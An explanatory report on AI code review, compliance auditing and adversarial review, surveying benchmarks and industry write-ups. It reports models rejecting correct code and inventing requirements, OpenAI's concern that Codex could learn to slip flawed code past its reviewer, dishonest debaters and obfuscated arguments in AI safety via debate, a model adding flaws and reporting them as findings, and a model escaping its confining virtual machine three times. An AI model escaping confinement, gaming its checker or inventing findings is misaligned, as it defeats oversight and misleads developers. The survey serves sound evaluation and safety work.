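Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports one blogger's experiment on how to word a review request. In more than 3,000 trials, five leading models wrote code for ten situations in which software commonly fails in production, then reviewed their own work. The self-reviews caught 13% of the failures that appear only after deployment. When the blogger asked what could break in production, the models named the failure every time.

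One task was a retry wrapper, which repeats a request when an outside service is briefly unavailable. The models wrote code that waits one second before the first retry, then two, then four. The longer waits give the service time to recover, but every copy of the program waits for the same intervals, so thousands of copies can retry at once and overload the service again. The usual fix is to add a random delay to each wait. Depending on the model, only 4% to 63% of the self-reviews mentioned the problem, and in one, the model concluded that "the logic is sound". But when the blogger asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the code at once, every model explained the failure and recommended the random delay.

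The models did worse when the failure depended on something outside the code. They wrote a scheduler for jobs such as daily emails. It works until a company runs two copies of it, and then every customer gets two emails. When reviewing their own code, four of the five models never caught this problem, and the fifth caught it 8% of the time. In another task, a review praised code for handling a database table row by row when the code loaded the whole table into memory.

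The experiment has several weaknesses. The blogger chose the ten situations, and each one contained a known failure, so the results can't show how many false warnings the same questions would produce on sound code. A question about 1,000 simultaneous clients also reveals much of the answer. And the models reviewed their work in the same session they wrote it in, so a fresh reviewer might do better.

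In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a more systematic test. They collected 212 real programming tasks in which the original developers' change had introduced a defect that was fixed a median of 88 days later. One change to how the Python testing tool pytest recognised separate Python installations passed human review. Twenty-three days later, a problem surfaced for users of conda, a popular package manager, because conda did not create the file that the new code looked for.

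Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the original tasks without mentioning the later defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they also avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect, the average success rate rose to 91.2%. The models could therefore repair most of the defects they had failed to anticipate, although these agents were writing code, and a full description of a defect reveals more than a reviewer's question would. Prompts to look ahead raised Claude Opus 5's score by 11 percentage points, but they often made models worse at the original task. That is a reason to give the questions to a separate debugger instead of adding them to the instructions of the model writing the code.

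@KatanaLarp (2026), the blogger behind the retry-wrapper test, points out that asking better questions may not help much, because a developer who knows to ask about synchronised retries would probably have noticed the missing delay anyway. A team can get around this by writing down its questions, perhaps after each serious failure, and having the debugger answer them for every relevant change. Developers who have never seen those failures would then benefit from their colleagues' experience. The shop's list might include what happens if two managers approve the same refund at the same moment, or if a sale produces more refund requests than the bank accepts.

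Longer and more demanding instructions can also make a reviewer reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, now an old model, could judge whether short programs met their requirements. On one set of problems, adding a request for an explanation cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0 but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Total errors more than doubled, but a team that counted only missed bugs would have seen an improvement.

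### How much effort and how many passes

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much reasoning a reviewer needs. They took changes to OpenAI's own code on which an earlier AI reviewer had made comments that people confirmed as correct, and had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same changes with different limits on how much text it could generate. Even when limited to a small fraction of the text generated to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious known issues. They report that a higher limit mainly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms.

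The result supports the idea that finding a flaw can take less work than writing correct code, but the test counted only known issues. If the reviewer used a larger budget to find a new bug, that bug could not count without further human checking. An earlier AI reviewer had found the known issues, so the test left out any bugs that reviewer missed. Recall on the bugs that AI reviewers find hardest could therefore be much lower.

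The reviewer found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on the Codex code fell faster as the budget shrank. The researchers suggest that AI-written code may be harder to verify. A team trying to save money should therefore be careful about giving AI-written changes the quickest reviews, even though they make up most of the volume.

Another way to spend more is to run several reviews and combine them. Yang and colleagues compared several arrangements using GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model. The table averages their results for bugs that people found before the code change was merged and bugs found afterward.

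| Arrangement | Known bugs named in the first five comments | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review, standard instructions | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| One review, instructions to be comprehensive | 63% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 60% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| Three reviews, merged | 61% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five reviews, merged | 62% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
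| One agent that delegates to others | 58% | 3.6 | $6.44 |

Changing the instructions worked slightly better than merging five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. The standard instructions were to report only important findings, while the comprehensive ones were to list more findings and then rank them by severity. Part of the gain probably came from findings the model would otherwise have discarded. The benchmark measures only whether a reviewer finds the known bug, so it doesn't measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

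The three merged reviews caught 61% of the bugs. If the reviews had been independent, they would have caught about 92%, by the same calculation as in the previous section. This suggests that the model mostly misses the same bugs each time, though the agent that merged the reviews may also have dropped some correct findings.

Weaker models may gain more from repeated reviews. *SWR-Bench* (2025) merged ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash and raised recall from about 14% to 30%. Its combined score for precision and recall implies that precision stayed at about 17%, so the extra reviews found more real problems without making the average report less reliable. About five of every six reports still did not match a known problem.

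These results can go out of date with each new model. The comprehensive instructions Yang and colleagues tried made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5, which already wrote about six comments per review. When they ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it started an average of nine helper agents per review, and costs rose sharply. A team should rerun its own tests when it changes models, and track costs as well as scores.

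### Merging, ranking and staying silent

When several agents review a change, some will report the same bug in different words. A merging step has to combine these reports without discarding a serious finding that only one agent made, and then decide which findings to show. Current models seem to rank their findings well. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 89% of the known bugs that a reviewer found were among its first three comments. A team can therefore let the debugger search widely and still show developers a short list.

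The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use to value a finding, applied earlier to the suspicion scores, can also determine where the list should end. With *p* as the chance that the finding is correct, it reads:

value = *p* × time saved − time to check − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the team would lose 120 minutes to a real bug if nobody caught it now, a developer needs 10 minutes to check the debugger's comment, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If the bug is real with probability *p*, reporting it saves an expected 120*p* − 10 − 15(1 − *p*) minutes, which simplifies to 135*p* − 25. This is positive when *p* is above 25/135, or about 19%, so the debugger should report a suspected bug above that threshold even if the bug is probably not real.

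If catching the bug would save only 12 minutes, the value is 27*p* − 25, and the comment is worth making only when *p* is above about 93%. A finding with a 60% chance of being correct therefore saves 56 minutes on average in the first case and loses about 9 minutes in the second. Trębacz and colleagues give the extreme example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which may do more harm than good to point out even if the finding is certainly correct.

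A single confidence threshold for all findings therefore works badly. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, a simpler tool than the company's product of the same name, scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. If those scores were probabilities, this rule would hide many 120-minute bugs worth reporting and post some 12-minute bugs not worth reporting. A team can do better by setting a lower threshold for more severe bugs. It also needs to check the scores against past findings, because findings scored 90 may not be correct 90% of the time.

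The formula also values each comment separately, but a developer who has just read four false alarms will probably read the fifth comment less carefully. A team could allow for this by increasing the formula's penalty for a false alarm. False alarms may do even more harm when a coding agent acts on comments that no person reads. *CIVER* (2026) warns that a false report can lead such an agent to change working code and introduce a new defect.

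### Why OpenAI uses a different checker in training

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer developers use needs a different design from the automated checks used in training, even though both judge code. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, these checks grade the model's attempts, and training reinforces whatever earns good grades.

The training-time checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, since no developer has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task. For the refund feature, OpenAI could give the checker the rule that two refunds of $450 on one order count as a single refund of $900, and the checker could then grade the code strictly against it. A deployed reviewer has only the shop's ambiguous sentence, so it shouldn't treat either reading as the correct one. Developers can also ignore it, so it has to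 keep their trust.

A strict checker would annoy developers if OpenAI deployed it, and a restrained reviewer would let too many mistakes through if it were used in training. The researchers also worry that a coding model will learn to please its checker too well, for example by writing overly cautious or stylised code. They therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task and monitor how well it grades code written by Codex.

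### OpenAI's results in everyday use

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

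OpenAI uses this comparison as an indirect test of whether Codex is learning to get flawed code past the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on AI-written code, that people care less about fixing code they didn't write, or that they give Codex less important work. But the budget experiment also found weaker review of AI-written code, so the gap deserves attention.

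The 46% and 53% don't measure precision either, because an author may change the code to satisfy the reviewer, or leave a real bug for later. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that an applied edit or a closed discussion doesn't prove that the problem is gone. And if Codex did learn to write bugs that the reviewer can't see, those bugs would produce no comments and wouldn't affect the percentages. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes afterwards, which is closer to what a team wants to know, but they give no figures.

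### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic released a more expensive system, Code Review, as a research preview in March 2026. Its documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the suspected bugs against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and attaches each one to the relevant line. It labels a finding "important" if the team should fix it before merging, "nit" if it is minor, and "pre-existing" if the bug was there before the change.

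Teams can adjust the system with a file of instructions that every agent receives. Anthropic suggests rules such as reporting at most five nits, skipping files that other programs generate, and citing a specific line of code for every claim about behaviour. A team can also have the system report only important findings after the first review of a pull request, so that a small fix doesn't prompt more comments about style. The documentation advises keeping the file short because a long one dilutes the most important rules. The shop could put its questions about refunds in this file.

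A review costs $15–25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. If a team has the system review every update to a pull request, six reviews could cost $90–150. The single Opus 5 reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests cost an average of $2.97 and took about ten minutes, though it reviewed different changes.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports results from the company's own use of the system. The share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. In one case, it warned that a routine-looking one-line change would stop a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed the problem and said afterwards that they would not have noticed it themselves.

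Anthropic also says that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true error rate may be higher. The announcement gives no recall figure, so we can't tell whether the extra agents find enough additional bugs to justify the price. InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who complained that Anthropic had not explained what each agent does, and another who objected that Claude was reviewing code written by Claude. The second objection is about a model's bias towards its own work, which adding more agents of the same model may not fix.

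Code Review never approves or blocks pull requests. If a review crashes or times out, the system reports the error but does not retry, and developers can still merge the change. It also skips reviews once an organisation reaches its monthly spending limit. A pull request without comments may therefore not have been reviewed at all. A team that wants to require a completed review, or to block changes with important findings, has to add that rule to its own merging process.

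## Auditing code against requirements, standards and laws

An AI compliance auditor has to report the clauses that the code satisfies as well as the ones it breaks, whereas an AI debugger only needs to report problems. The auditor applies a rule from outside the development team, and the people who read its report, such as a finance director or a regulator, may have had no part in the work. They need to see which parts of the rule the auditor checked, what it found for each, and the evidence.

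An audit can also fail code that has no bugs. The refund feature could do everything the developer asked and still break the shop's finance policy, which bans self-approved refunds and unrecorded approvals.

### The procedure, worked on one rule

*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025) describes how human reviewers check Android apps against privacy law. The reviewers scan the codebase for suspicious parts, narrow these down to the lines that collect or send data, and justify each finding by citing an article of the law. Each finding needs a file, a line and an article number so that others can trace it. An AI auditor can work the same way, but it should first list the parts of the rule so that others can tell whether the audit covered all of them.

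The auditor makes that list by splitting the rule into clauses it can test. In *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), an AI model writes two conditions for each provision of a law, one for when it applies and one for what counts as complying. The model then turns both into yes-or-no questions about who the provision binds, what it requires, when and where.

Their method judges written descriptions of cases, not source code, but one of their examples shows why the splitting matters. An agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 but didn't publish the details until October 2021. Korean privacy law requires that people be able to look up such details at any time. An AI model judged the agency compliant because it had published the details, overlooking the 16-month delay. A separate question about dates exposed the violation.

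Asking who the rule binds reveals a gap between the shop's policy and its code. The policy is about people, but the code deals only with accounts, and one employee might have two. An audit of the refund feature might produce the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| Clause | Place in the code | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account can approve its own request on the approval screen | Server function behind the screen | The function compares the two account numbers, and a test self-approval failed | Met |
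| No account can approve its own request by any other route | Script for approving refunds in bulk | The script makes no comparison, and a test self-approval succeeded | Not met |
| The system records every approval | Both of the above | Test approvals by both routes appeared in the log | Met |
| Nobody can use two accounts to request and approve the same refund | Account set-up | Nothing in the code links accounts to employees | Undecidable from the code |

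Finding the relevant code is often the hardest step, particularly when the violation is a missing check. No line of the bulk script looks wrong, so the auditor has to find every route by which a refund can be approved and show that each includes the comparison.

*SC Bench A Large Scale Dataset for Smart Contract Auditing* tested whether GPT-4 could find violations of the ERC rules in smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and the ERC rules are technical standards for them. GPT-4 found only 0.9% of the violations when given the contracts and the rules. It found 22.9% when given the relevant rule and the place in the code, and asked a true-or-false question. That is still poor, since each question concerned a real violation and random guessing would have caught about half. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result suggests that an auditor can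 miss a violation even when shown the rule and the code that breaks it.

Evidence should come from running the code where possible, as with the test self-approvals in the table. The auditor also shouldn't inherit the author model's assumptions. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a coding agent writes the program and a second agent audits the finished version, starting without the coding agent's conversation. The auditor builds the program, runs it on selected inputs and compares the results with the specification and a checklist of features. If a required behaviour is missing or wrong, the coding agent repairs the program and the auditor checks it again.

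The auditor needs a third verdict, "undecidable", besides "met" and "not met". Otherwise it has to guess about facts the code doesn't contain. The third verdict is useful if it comes with a question that somebody can answer. Here, the shop could ask whoever manages staff accounts whether any employee has two accounts. The report should also identify the exact versions of the code and the policy, because a new script could violate a clause that the old code met.

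### Turning findings into fixed checks

If an auditor keeps finding the same violation, the team should write an automatic check for it. The shop could add a test that runs whenever the code changes and tries every known route to self-approval. It could also let only one function mark refunds as approved, and reject any change that marks them as approved elsewhere in the code. These checks take very little compute and return the same result every time, unlike an AI auditor.

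This idea predates AI review. *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) presents a tool called SOLAR. All contracts that follow a standard share the same rules, so an expert can write those rules as formal conditions once, and SOLAR can check any number of contracts against them.

AI models can now do some of the translation. SymGPT (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate ERC rules into a formal language. A conventional program then looks for violations by symbolic execution, which runs the code with symbols instead of particular values and so covers many possible inputs at once. SymGPT reported 5,783 violations in 4,000 real contracts, of which 1,375 offered a clear way to steal money. Because the program checks the code by a fixed procedure, a person can check the translation of a rule once and reuse it.

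A fixed check can still fail if it receives wrong information. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tests automatic checks that apply data-protection rules to AI agents as they work, for example in customer service. The checks made no errors when the system identified the categories of data perfectly. With 10% noise in that step, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and false alarms rose to as much as 16%. The researchers concluded that reliability depended more on identifying the data correctly than on the logic of the rules.

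For some coding standards, conventional analysis tools already do most of the checking. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tests AI-written code against MISRA C++:2008, a set of rules for C++ in safety-critical systems. The models did not reliably follow the standard, but a conventional tool found the violations, and each model could correct a violation once told about it. A team with such a tool can use its AI auditor only for rules that the tool can't check.

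### How often AI models reject correct code

The simplest audit checks whether a program meets a written requirement. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, a March 2026 study also cited in the previous section. They used more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with one correct program and one faulty one. Five models read a requirement and a program and judged, without running the program, whether it met the requirement.

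Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. The next also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the error rates on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
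|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt made all five models stricter, GPT-4o most of all. The results were worse on MBPP, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and GPT-4o rejected 87.9% with the longest (the 451 wrong rejections mentioned in the previous section). These collections are so widely used that the models had probably seen many of the correct solutions in training, which makes the rejections more surprising.

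The models accepted faulty code most often on QuixBugs, a small collection of classic algorithms with known defects. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs, Gemini 22.5% and Claude 5%. A low acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell faulty code from correct code, since a model that rejected every program would also have a low rate.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations a model gave for wrongly rejecting code by the main reason given. In 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would go wrong. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. It made mistaken claims about boundary cases in 13% and misread the requirement in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

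The explanations were also unreliable, even when the verdict was right. Models that correctly rejected a faulty program nearly always described the symptom accurately, such as a wrong result, but they identified the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In these cases, GPT-4o had usually rejected code that its explanation described as correct, while Gemini had usually approved code despite describing a fault in it. GPT-4o did the grading in this part of the study, so the exact figures may be off. Such mistakes matter more in an audit than in debugging because the explanation is what a third party will check.

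As a remedy, Jin and Chen used the model's own correction as a test. If a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions. If the original passed the tests and the fix either behaved the same way or failed, they overturned the rejection. This cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, but the share of faulty programs accepted rose slightly in most cases. The method relied on the collections' official tests, which a team auditing new code won't have. Their other suggestion, which is easier to adopt, is to require the auditor to cite the exact clause, give an input that violates it, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations.

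The tasks were short functions, and some requirements may have been ambiguous, which could make a rejection defensible. Newer models may also do much better. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 12 HumanEval tasks, each with a clean version and one with a seeded flaw. Every version came with a formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program satisfies a stated condition. All the proofs were valid, even those for the flawed versions. A flawed version's proof could, for instance, describe a different program from the one delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements all matched an expert's labels, so it didn't wrongly reject any clean version it judged. However, twelve tasks are too few to establish a low error rate, and the expert co-wrote the study and knew the proposed labels in advance.

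### Privacy law and licences

Checking code against a law is harder than checking it against a description of what a function should return. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested 11 automated methods on violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The researchers collected 1,951 violations of 23 articles of the law from 15 open-source Android projects. Three graduate researchers labelled the violations, and an expert in technology and law checked the labels.

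In one task, each method had to name an article that the code violated. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, named a correct article on its first guess 61.6% of the time when it saw only the relevant lines. The best result on whole files was 17.4%, from an agent that could search the code and look up articles. That is very low, given that one article, on the lawfulness of processing, accounts for 23% of all recorded violations. An audit normally starts with whole files, so the 61.6% figure applies only after something else has found the relevant lines.

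The methods did even worse when they had to list every article a piece of code violated. The best macro-F1 score was 5.75%. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each article, then averages across articles. A low score is more likely because rare articles count as much as common ones, and some had only one example. Ran and colleagues concluded that current methods are better suited to initial flagging of risks than to exhaustive audits.

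The benchmark can't measure how often an AI auditor would wrongly flag lawful code, because every record is a violation. More than half the records come from one remote-control spyware program, which the researchers included for its clear violations, so the results may not apply to an online shop. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one record labels a line that opens the camera as a violation of the article on security because the code doesn't document its processing, which seems an odd reason to find a security violation.

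The same three researchers built a similar benchmark, CompliBench, for the privacy laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. They found that locating violations was a major bottleneck, and that models good at judging selected code could still be bad at finding violations. They report the overall scores inconsistently, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model. The best model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 0.33, in the abstract, but GPT-4o, with 0.27, in the list of contributions.

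To check whether a software licence lets a developer use a piece of code, an auditor needs to know where the code came from. Reading the code isn't enough, because two identical functions can have different origins. In the refund example, the auditor could not decide whether the code met a licence clause without searching for its origin. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches for the likely origin and licence of AI-generated code, and *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examines licence risks in software built on language models.

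### Comparisons with human auditors

Neither privacy benchmark measures how well people would do on the same tasks. The few existing comparisons with people come from researchers testing their own tools. SymGPT outperformed six automated tools and an auditing service run by security experts. But ERC rules are unusually precise, and smart contracts are small enough for a tool to analyse in full, so this result is weak evidence of how well a tool would apply a general privacy law to a large application.

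*Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns technical requirements of the EU AI Act into automatic checks and compares their results with those of a manual audit by a team of lawyers and engineers. It reports that the checks reproduce the team's findings with a fraction of the labour. The result comes from two deployments, and matching the manual audit doesn't show that either method found every violation.

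SRLabs, a security consultancy, had less encouraging results. Its *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) reports that about 80% of the AI findings in the company's code audits were false positives. Its auditors start by hand, then use AI to help map the code and check the quality of the audit. The figure predates current models and comes from a company that sells human expertise, but it is consistent with the over-strict verdicts in Jin and Chen's study.

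Some researchers check an AI auditor's findings against a conventional tool's. In *SmartEval* (2026), when the AI auditor reported a type of vulnerability in a smart contract, a rule-based tool also reported that type 79.4% of the time. The paper treats this as confirmation that the vulnerabilities were real. But the two tools could have flagged different lines, and comparing them can't detect vulnerabilities that both missed.

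### Vague rules and facts outside the code

Many rules don't specify exactly what code has to do. In an example from Ran and colleagues, a line that reads a phone's device identifier might be a lawful security measure or unlawful tracking, depending on why the app collects the identifier and whether the user agreed. An auditor that sees only the line can't tell which it is, and a model that tends to invent requirements may supply its own interpretation. The team should settle such questions before the audit and write down the answers. The shop's policy requires a record of every approval but doesn't cover whether an administrator may delete that record. If the finance director decides that nobody may, the auditor has another clause to test.

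Other clauses cover things that don't appear in code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a platform that AI agents wrote for a healthcare practice subject to US health-privacy law. The law's security rule requires administrative and physical safeguards as well as technical ones. An AI auditor could inspect the platform's access controls, but the code wouldn't show whether the practice had trained its staff or locked up its computers. The platform's operator could also commission wider audits, in which new agents examined the system's records as well as its code. An auditor can use records to answer some questions that it can't answer from code, if the records are accurate.

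Over-strict verdicts can lead to new violations, as well as take up developers' time with false alarms. For example, the auditor might decide that a proper record of a refund must include the customer's full card details, even though the policy doesn't require them. A coding agent that acts on the report might then start storing those details, which could break the shop's privacy rules. This mistake is easier to catch if the auditor quotes the exact words of the policy.

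The opposite risk is that people will take a clean report as proof of compliance. The auditor may have missed a route through the code or checked only the technical clauses. Ran and colleagues warn that developers should treat the output of tools tested on their benchmark as a signal of possible risk, not as a legally binding verdict. The healthcare study did not assess whether the platform complied with the law, and the comparison in *Governance-as-Code* does not establish that a regulator would accept automatic checks in place of the manual audit. A company that needs an audit for legal purposes has to find out from the law or the regulator what counts as one and who must sign it.

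## Adversarial review and how to confirm what it finds

A reviewer told only to assess the refund feature could read the approval check and report that it looks reasonable. An adversarial reviewer told to get $900 out of the shop without a manager's approval must instead produce a series of requests that works, or report that its attempts failed.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the core of its bug-finding instructions tells the model that "there is a bug in this part of the code" and asks for a test case that demonstrates it. As in the retry-wrapper experiment, a pointed request may bring out a failure that a general review misses, but a model told that a bug exists may also invent one. Mozilla doesn't compare its wording with a neutral request, so its results can't show how much the wording contributes. Asking for a test case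 matters at least as much as the wording, because the model usually can't write one that demonstrates an invented bug.

### Why an opponent might help a weaker judge

The theoretical case for adversarial review comes from *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their human overseers. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but only has to settle the narrow point that ends up deciding the argument.

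Suppose the two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to check. The first system states what the calculation produced after step 512. If its final answer is wrong, one of the two halves must contain an error, and the opponent picks that half. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. Each extra round doubles the length of calculation that the judge can settle.

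Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows modestly with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that this class includes many problems the judge could not solve alone or check from one system's written proof.

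In code review, an adversarial reviewer can test the author model's claim that every refund above $500 needs approval by looking for one that goes through without it. If the reviewer reports such a refund, the developer can check that one case instead of the whole payments system.

But the argument depends on the honest side being able to find the error, which may not be the case in real reviews. In the calculation, the honest side must know the correct value at every midpoint, which could take an astronomical number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

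A dishonest system could also give an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can detect that there is an error but can't locate it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a December 2020 forum post on this "obfuscated arguments problem". The equivalent in software would be a convoluted change that the reviewer suspects is faulty but can't make fail.

Debate also depends on the judge deciding correctly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that debate is vulnerable to errors of human-like judgement. With code, the developer can often run the disputed case instead of deciding which side argued better.

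Finally, the two systems must actually compete. In everyday code review, one model often plays both roles, and telling the reviewer to attack the code gives it nothing to gain from winning. Irving and colleagues also warn that training systems to debate could be unsafe even if the fully trained systems would be aligned. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, so it offers little evidence about code.

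The general result also assumes perfect play. Real reviewers miss flaws, so a failed attempt to get the $900 is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

### From a suspected flaw to a tested repair

Teams that use AI to search for security flaws follow much the same loop. The reviewer proposes a flaw and tries to reproduce it in isolation. The team discards any flaw that nobody can reproduce, removes duplicates, fixes the rest and tests the fixes.

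Mozilla splits the first step into many small jobs. Each agent gets one file to examine and its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that Mozilla deletes afterwards. Mozilla uses human judgment and automated signals to choose the files. A narrow target keeps the agent from skimming, though the agent could miss a flaw that depends on a file nobody selected.

The next step is to test the suspicion. For the refund feature, the reviewer would issue two $450 refunds in a copy of the shop with a fake bank and record whether both went through without approval. Mozilla tried having older models such as GPT-4 read risky code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The approach became practical when agents could write and run tests, and drop the suspicions that the tests didn't support. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recommends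 accepting a finding only with a minimal way to reproduce it, a failing test, or an argument tracing how untrusted input reaches a sensitive action. Mozilla now also requires reproducible tests from outside researchers who want a reward.

A test can still mislead if the reviewer changes the wrong part of the system to make it work. For some tests, Mozilla lets the model alter Firefox, but only the part the test assumes an attacker already controls. Without such a rule, the model could add a flaw and then report it as a finding. The refund reviewer should likewise be free to change what an employee's browser sends, but not the server's approval check.

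Isolation needs care because an agent that is good at finding flaws may find them in its own container. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reports that the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from a virtual machine meant to confine agents, and the model escaped three times. The shop's copy should contain no real customer data or bank passwords, so that an escape does less harm.

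Discarding every finding that fails to reproduce also loses some real flaws. For example, the shop's fake bank might accept any number of requests and hide a failure that occurs only when the real bank refuses them. A team could keep serious but unconfirmed suspicions on a separate list.

A reproduced behaviour may also be harmless or intended. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) found that models rate everything as critical unless somebody tells them how to judge severity. The most helpful guidance was each project's own documentation of the attacks it tries to prevent and the behaviour it considers safe.

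Duplicate reports are easier to handle. According to Trail of Bits, even simple AI tools match new reports to existing ones well, particularly if they compare the affected lines of code. Merging duplicates before repairs begin prevents two developers from fixing the same flaw in different ways.

The test that exposed the flaw should fail before the repair and pass afterwards, but a repair can pass that test and still be wrong. For example, if the shop allowed only one refund per order, it would stop the $450 trick but would also block the second refund for a customer who returned two items a week apart. The team therefore needs to rerun its existing tests, try variations of the attack, and check that legitimate uses near the repaired code still work.

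When several flaws have the same cause, changing the design may work better than repairing each flaw separately. Mozilla used to receive reports of attacks on Firefox that all tampered with a shared part of the browser's privileged code. It locked that part by default, and its logs later showed AI agents repeatedly trying the same method and failing.

### What confirmation removed in Theori's test

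In July 2026, the security company Theori tested its own scanner, Xint, on 28 applications that AI models had written or rewritten. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes 27 small apps that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built from scratch, some from a careful specification and some from a casual request for a message board. The 28th was Gnuboard7, a mature message-board program that AI had restructured to make it more secure. Xint scanned each app once, which took about 30 minutes, plus 10 for validation.

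| Stage | 27 new apps | Rewritten app | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detections | 2,160 | 6,667 | 8,827 |
| Distinct findings | 260 | 253 | 513 |
| Confirmed findings | 196 | 238 | 434 |

The total fell by 95%, almost entirely because merging removed duplicates. Of the 8,393 detections that dropped out, 8,314 repeated another detection and only 79 were distinct findings that failed confirmation. Those 79 made up 15% of all distinct findings, with a rate of 25% in the new apps and 6% in the rewritten one. Without merging, a developer would have seen each problem an average of 17 times.

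It isn't clear how strong the confirmation was. The document says in one place that working demonstrations proved all 434 flaws exploitable, but its caveats say that the findings "are not exploit-proven" and that Theori checked them against the source code without running live exploits. Theori also sells the scanner and had no human reviewers to compare it with.

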